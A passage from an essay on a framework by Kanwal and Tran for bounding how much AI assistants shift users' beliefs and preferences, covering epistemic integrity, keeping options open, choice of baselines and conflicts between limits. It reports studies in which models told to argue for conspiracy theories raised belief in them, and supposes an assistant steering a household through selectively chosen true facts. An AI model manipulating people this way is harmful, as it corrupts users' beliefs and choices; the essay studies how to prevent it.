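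**Epistemic integrity** is the limit that separates those two cases. It requires that the expected error in any factual belief that shapes a person's preferences not increase from one step to the next. The chatbot that invented 8K televisions would break this rule. Developers can partly enforce it. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which models told to argue for a conspiracy theory made people believe it more, but an instruction to use only accurate information greatly weakened the effect.

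Users can't be expected to enforce the rule themselves. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt lied to. An assistant could also steer the household towards curry without saying anything false, by mentioning only the facts that favour curry.

**Empowerment under uncertainty** requires an assistant to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she wants or when her preferences are unstable. For example, a household assistant might order her meals a week at a time instead of signing her up for a year. The assistant should also avoid narrowing what she is able to want later, though it is much harder to check whether it has done so.

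Kanwal and Tran accept the objection that someone has to choose the limits. They leave open the baseline, the distance measure, the size of the budget and the standard of factual error, and describe these as partly moral choices that their framework makes visible. The choice of baseline alone can decide a case. If an assistant helps a smoker quit, all of her progress counts as influence when compared with no help, but almost none of it might count when compared with good medical advice. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for education, and warn that doing nothing is a poor baseline where people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

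The limits can also conflict. If correcting one false belief would change what a person wants by more than $\delta_{\max}$, the assistant may have to leave her with the false belief. Epistemic integrity allows this because it only forbids making errors worse, but it would be an odd way to protect her, and someone would have to decide which limit takes priority.

Users could set some of these limits themselves, which would at least keep the decision with the people it affects. But Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that the wording of a question affects the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. If an assistant asked its user how much it may influence her, its wording could affect her answer, so someone else should write the question. Her answer would also reflect her preferences that day, so she would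 need a chance to revise it later.

Kanwal and Tran argue that these requirements should grow with a system's influence, so not every product would have to meet all of them. An assistant that only plans dinners would probably be exempt. A companion that someone confides in every night is a stronger candidate for the requirements, but applying the rule would require the long-run measurements of influence that are still missing.
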